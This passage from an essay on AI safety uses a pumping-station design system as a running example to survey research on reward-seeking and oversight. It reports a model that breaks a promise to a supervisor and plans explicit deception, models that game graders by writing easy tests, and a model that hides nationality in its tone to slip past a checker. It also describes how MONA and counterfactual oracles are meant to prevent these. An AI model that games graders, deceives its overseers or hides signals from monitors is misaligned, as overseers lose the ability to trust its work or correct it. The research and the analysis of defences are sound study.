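Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a low-compute training method that adds a small set of new parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. The effect vanished in their experiments when they trained all the parameters. Tang and colleagues later found it in a small model trained that way, so LoRA isn't necessary. There is stronger evidence that the effect is fragile. One of the student models in the LoRA experiments mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when its standing instructions matched those from training,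 but in only 12.9% when the researchers removed them. A model without this training mentioned wolves in 8.9%.

Better inspection is unlikely to solve the problem. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports a test with records of an AI agent's actions, which resemble implementer reports more than number sequences do. The teacher preferred destructive actions. After a keyword filter removed the visible examples, a language model checked the remaining 1,200 records and found one more to remove. The students still picked up the preference, at an average rate of 41.8% compared with 35.5% before the extra check, though results varied a lot between runs.

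All of these experiments transferred preferences or habits. They don't show that a filter's knowledge of planning law could pass to a design system in the same way. A cautious firm could still build the filter and the design system on different base models. It could also leave the filter no choice about what to write. The teachers' numbers carried traits because the teachers could choose them freely. If a letter gives the limit as 45, a correct filter has to send 45, whatever its own preferences.

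### Does training on approvals teach a system to please approvers?

Suppose a developer rewards the system whenever an office approves one of its designs. The system might learn to design better stations, or it might learn to do whatever gets the office's approval. The two look the same as long as the office approves only good stations.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart in language models. The paper studies OpenAI's o3 at several stages of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. The reward comes from a grader, an automated process that scores the model's output. This training run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

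The researchers took two copies of the model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one way of writing a loop in a program and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents swapped the two styles. The documents covered only these preferences and not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then wrote code. If each used the style its grader was described as rewarding, they were favouring the grader over the users.

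The researchers had to give the users the opposite preference because, in earlier trials, a model told about only one party's taste sometimes concluded that everyone else shared it. They also tested the method on three models that they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but it did less well with the model trained to please users.

Across 14 coding tests, o3's tendency to side with the grader grew during training. Its choices between the other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

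A test of honesty gave more worrying results. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then found it couldn't finish the task without it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, OpenAI's leadership and the grader had opposite preferences in the documents. The late version was very honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty, and rarely honest when it believed only the leadership did. In one case it described its plan as explicit deception in its written reasoning, then carried it out.

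Training that rewarded cheating strengthened this tendency. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to exploit flaws in its tests. The grader's supposed loop preference changed this version's behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

A permit office that approves or refuses designs has the same role as the grader. A system trained on approvals might similarly keep the generator quiet at every house while the office appears to check every house, but stop when evidence shows that the officer measures at only one. The analogy is inexact because a firm might collect only a few hundred planning decisions, which would exert much less pressure on the system than the vast numbers of graded attempts used in reinforcement learning for a model like o3.

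A developer could get round that shortage by using the old reports to train a program that predicts approvals, then letting the design system practise against it a million times. This would make the problem worse, because the program would become the grader and the design system would have many chances to find the program's mistakes.

The same method could test a design system. Researchers would train one copy on documents in which the permit office prefers brick and the town's engineers prefer concrete, and another on documents with these preferences reversed. They would then check whose preference each copy's drawings followed. Both copies would have to be discarded afterwards, because they would have learned about permit offices from the documents.

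### Keeping the versions that pass

If developers keep the versions of a system whose designs get permits and drop the rest, they can teach it to please approvers without giving it any reports. This is outer-loop optimisation, which *Thoughts on Human Models* treats as the lesser worry, but it can still have a considerable effect.

In an invented example, a tenth of a developer's trial versions happen to use a trick: they point generators away from the house where the officer measures. Their designs pass at 90% of sites, while the other versions' designs pass at 60%. The developer tries every version at five sites and keeps those that pass at all five. A version with the trick has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of being kept, and a version without it has a 0.6⁵, or 8%, chance. The share of versions with the trick therefore rises from 10% to 46%, and to 86% if the developer repeats the test at five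 more sites.

No version in this example represents the fact that the officer exists. Resets don't help either, because they return the system to the state the developer selected. By the counting argument, a choice among 16 versions can carry up to four bits about the office's rules, and each later round of selection can add more.

The remedy is to select for something other than permits. If the developer measured the noise at every house and ignored the office's decision, the trick would bring no advantage. This works for noise because engineers can measure it, but they have no way to measure whether a building suits its street.

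### Rewarding foresight instead of permits

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method of training that keeps outcomes out of the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an action on the sum of the rewards that follow it:

r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … + r_T

An early action can therefore earn credit for setting up a trick that pays off later. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action only on its own immediate reward and an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be:

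rᴵ + rᴬ

The overseer makes the forecast without seeing the outcome. The system can still learn to take steps that help later, but only if the overseer can see why they would.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write valid but very easy tests, and then poor programs that passed them. With MONA, its programs scored lower on its own tests but higher on better tests that the researchers had withheld.

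In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode the nationality in its tone. It described the same finances favourably when the applicant was Welsh and doubtfully when she was English, and the program that checked for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. The model trained with MONA didn't do this, and its decisions were about as good as possible without using nationality.

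At the pumping station, an engineer would score each revision before anyone submitted it. In the plan to avoid an environmental review by building two small stations instead of one large one, ordinary training could give the system credit for drawing the first small station, because the pair eventually gets its permits. Under MONA, that drawing would earn a good score only if the engineer thought it was a sensible step.

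If the engineer scores revisions by their chance of getting a permit, she may reward the trick herself. Farquhar and colleagues see a similar danger in relying on stronger forecasters, such as a prediction market. Traders might notice a hidden signal in the loan summaries and forecast a high score without mentioning that nobody wanted the signal there. A planning consultant paid for accurate permit forecasts would have the same incentive. The town should ask its overseer whether the revision makes a better station.

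The protection also disappears if outcomes start to affect the score again. When the researchers based approval on how a fixed copy of the model would finish the loan task, the trained model again learned to influence that copy through its tone. A firm that scored each revision by submitting it to a simulated permit office would make the same mistake.

A more basic limit for a design-only AI is that MONA removes the incentive for tricks that need several steps, but not for tricks that fit into one, and a complete drawing of a pumping station is a single step. If the drawing points the generator away from the officer's sound meter and the engineer doesn't notice, the system gets its reward. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps small enough for the overseer to judge, which here would mean scoring the generator, the pipework and the enclosure one at a time. They didn't recommend MONA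 for the systems of early 2025, because it may reduce performance and the risks were still limited.

MONA also needs a good overseer for every step, and people are expensive. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried replacing the overseer with a trained program in the simplest of the original environments, a grid where an agent can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval. This small pilot used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the agent had probably just not learned much, and the result doesn't settle whether a program can do the engineer's part.

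### Learning only from answers nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) take a stricter approach. An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions, and they make the worst-case assumption that it is clever enough to manipulate anyone who reads its answers. Their "counterfactual oracle" gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

Usually, the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero and then read its answer. Occasionally, at random, they hide the answer from everyone. An automatic system later compares the hidden answer with what happened in the world and rewards the oracle for accuracy, for instance with minus the square of its error. The answer can affect the reward only through its accuracy, so influencing readers can't increase the reward.

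The drawback is that it predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction. In a small experiment, an oracle forecast the profits of 26 invented companies, whose profits depended partly on the published forecast. A company that would otherwise have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the oracle published a forecast of 6. The oracle learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its forecasts were hidden, but its published forecasts stayed wrong.

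This is a serious difficulty for a design, because if nobody reads the drawing, the station doesn't get built and there is no report. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge the same problem with medicine, where an oracle can usefully answer whether a treatment will work only if somebody tests the treatment in the hidden cases. Here, an automatic system would have to apply for permits and build stations from drawings that no engineer had checked.

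The method suits the parts of the job that don't involve an implementer. A simulator could score hidden drawings for flow, pressure and noise, and the system could learn hydraulics without having a reader to impress, though it would learn nothing about permits.

An oracle could also forecast the permit office's decisions on other people's applications, which the office will make whether or not anyone reads the forecast. It would have no incentive to tell people what they want to hear, but it would learn a lot about permit offices, so the town would have to keep it apart from the design system. If the firm used the oracle's forecasts to reward the design system, the design system could learn to make designs that get good forecasts rather than designs the office would approve.
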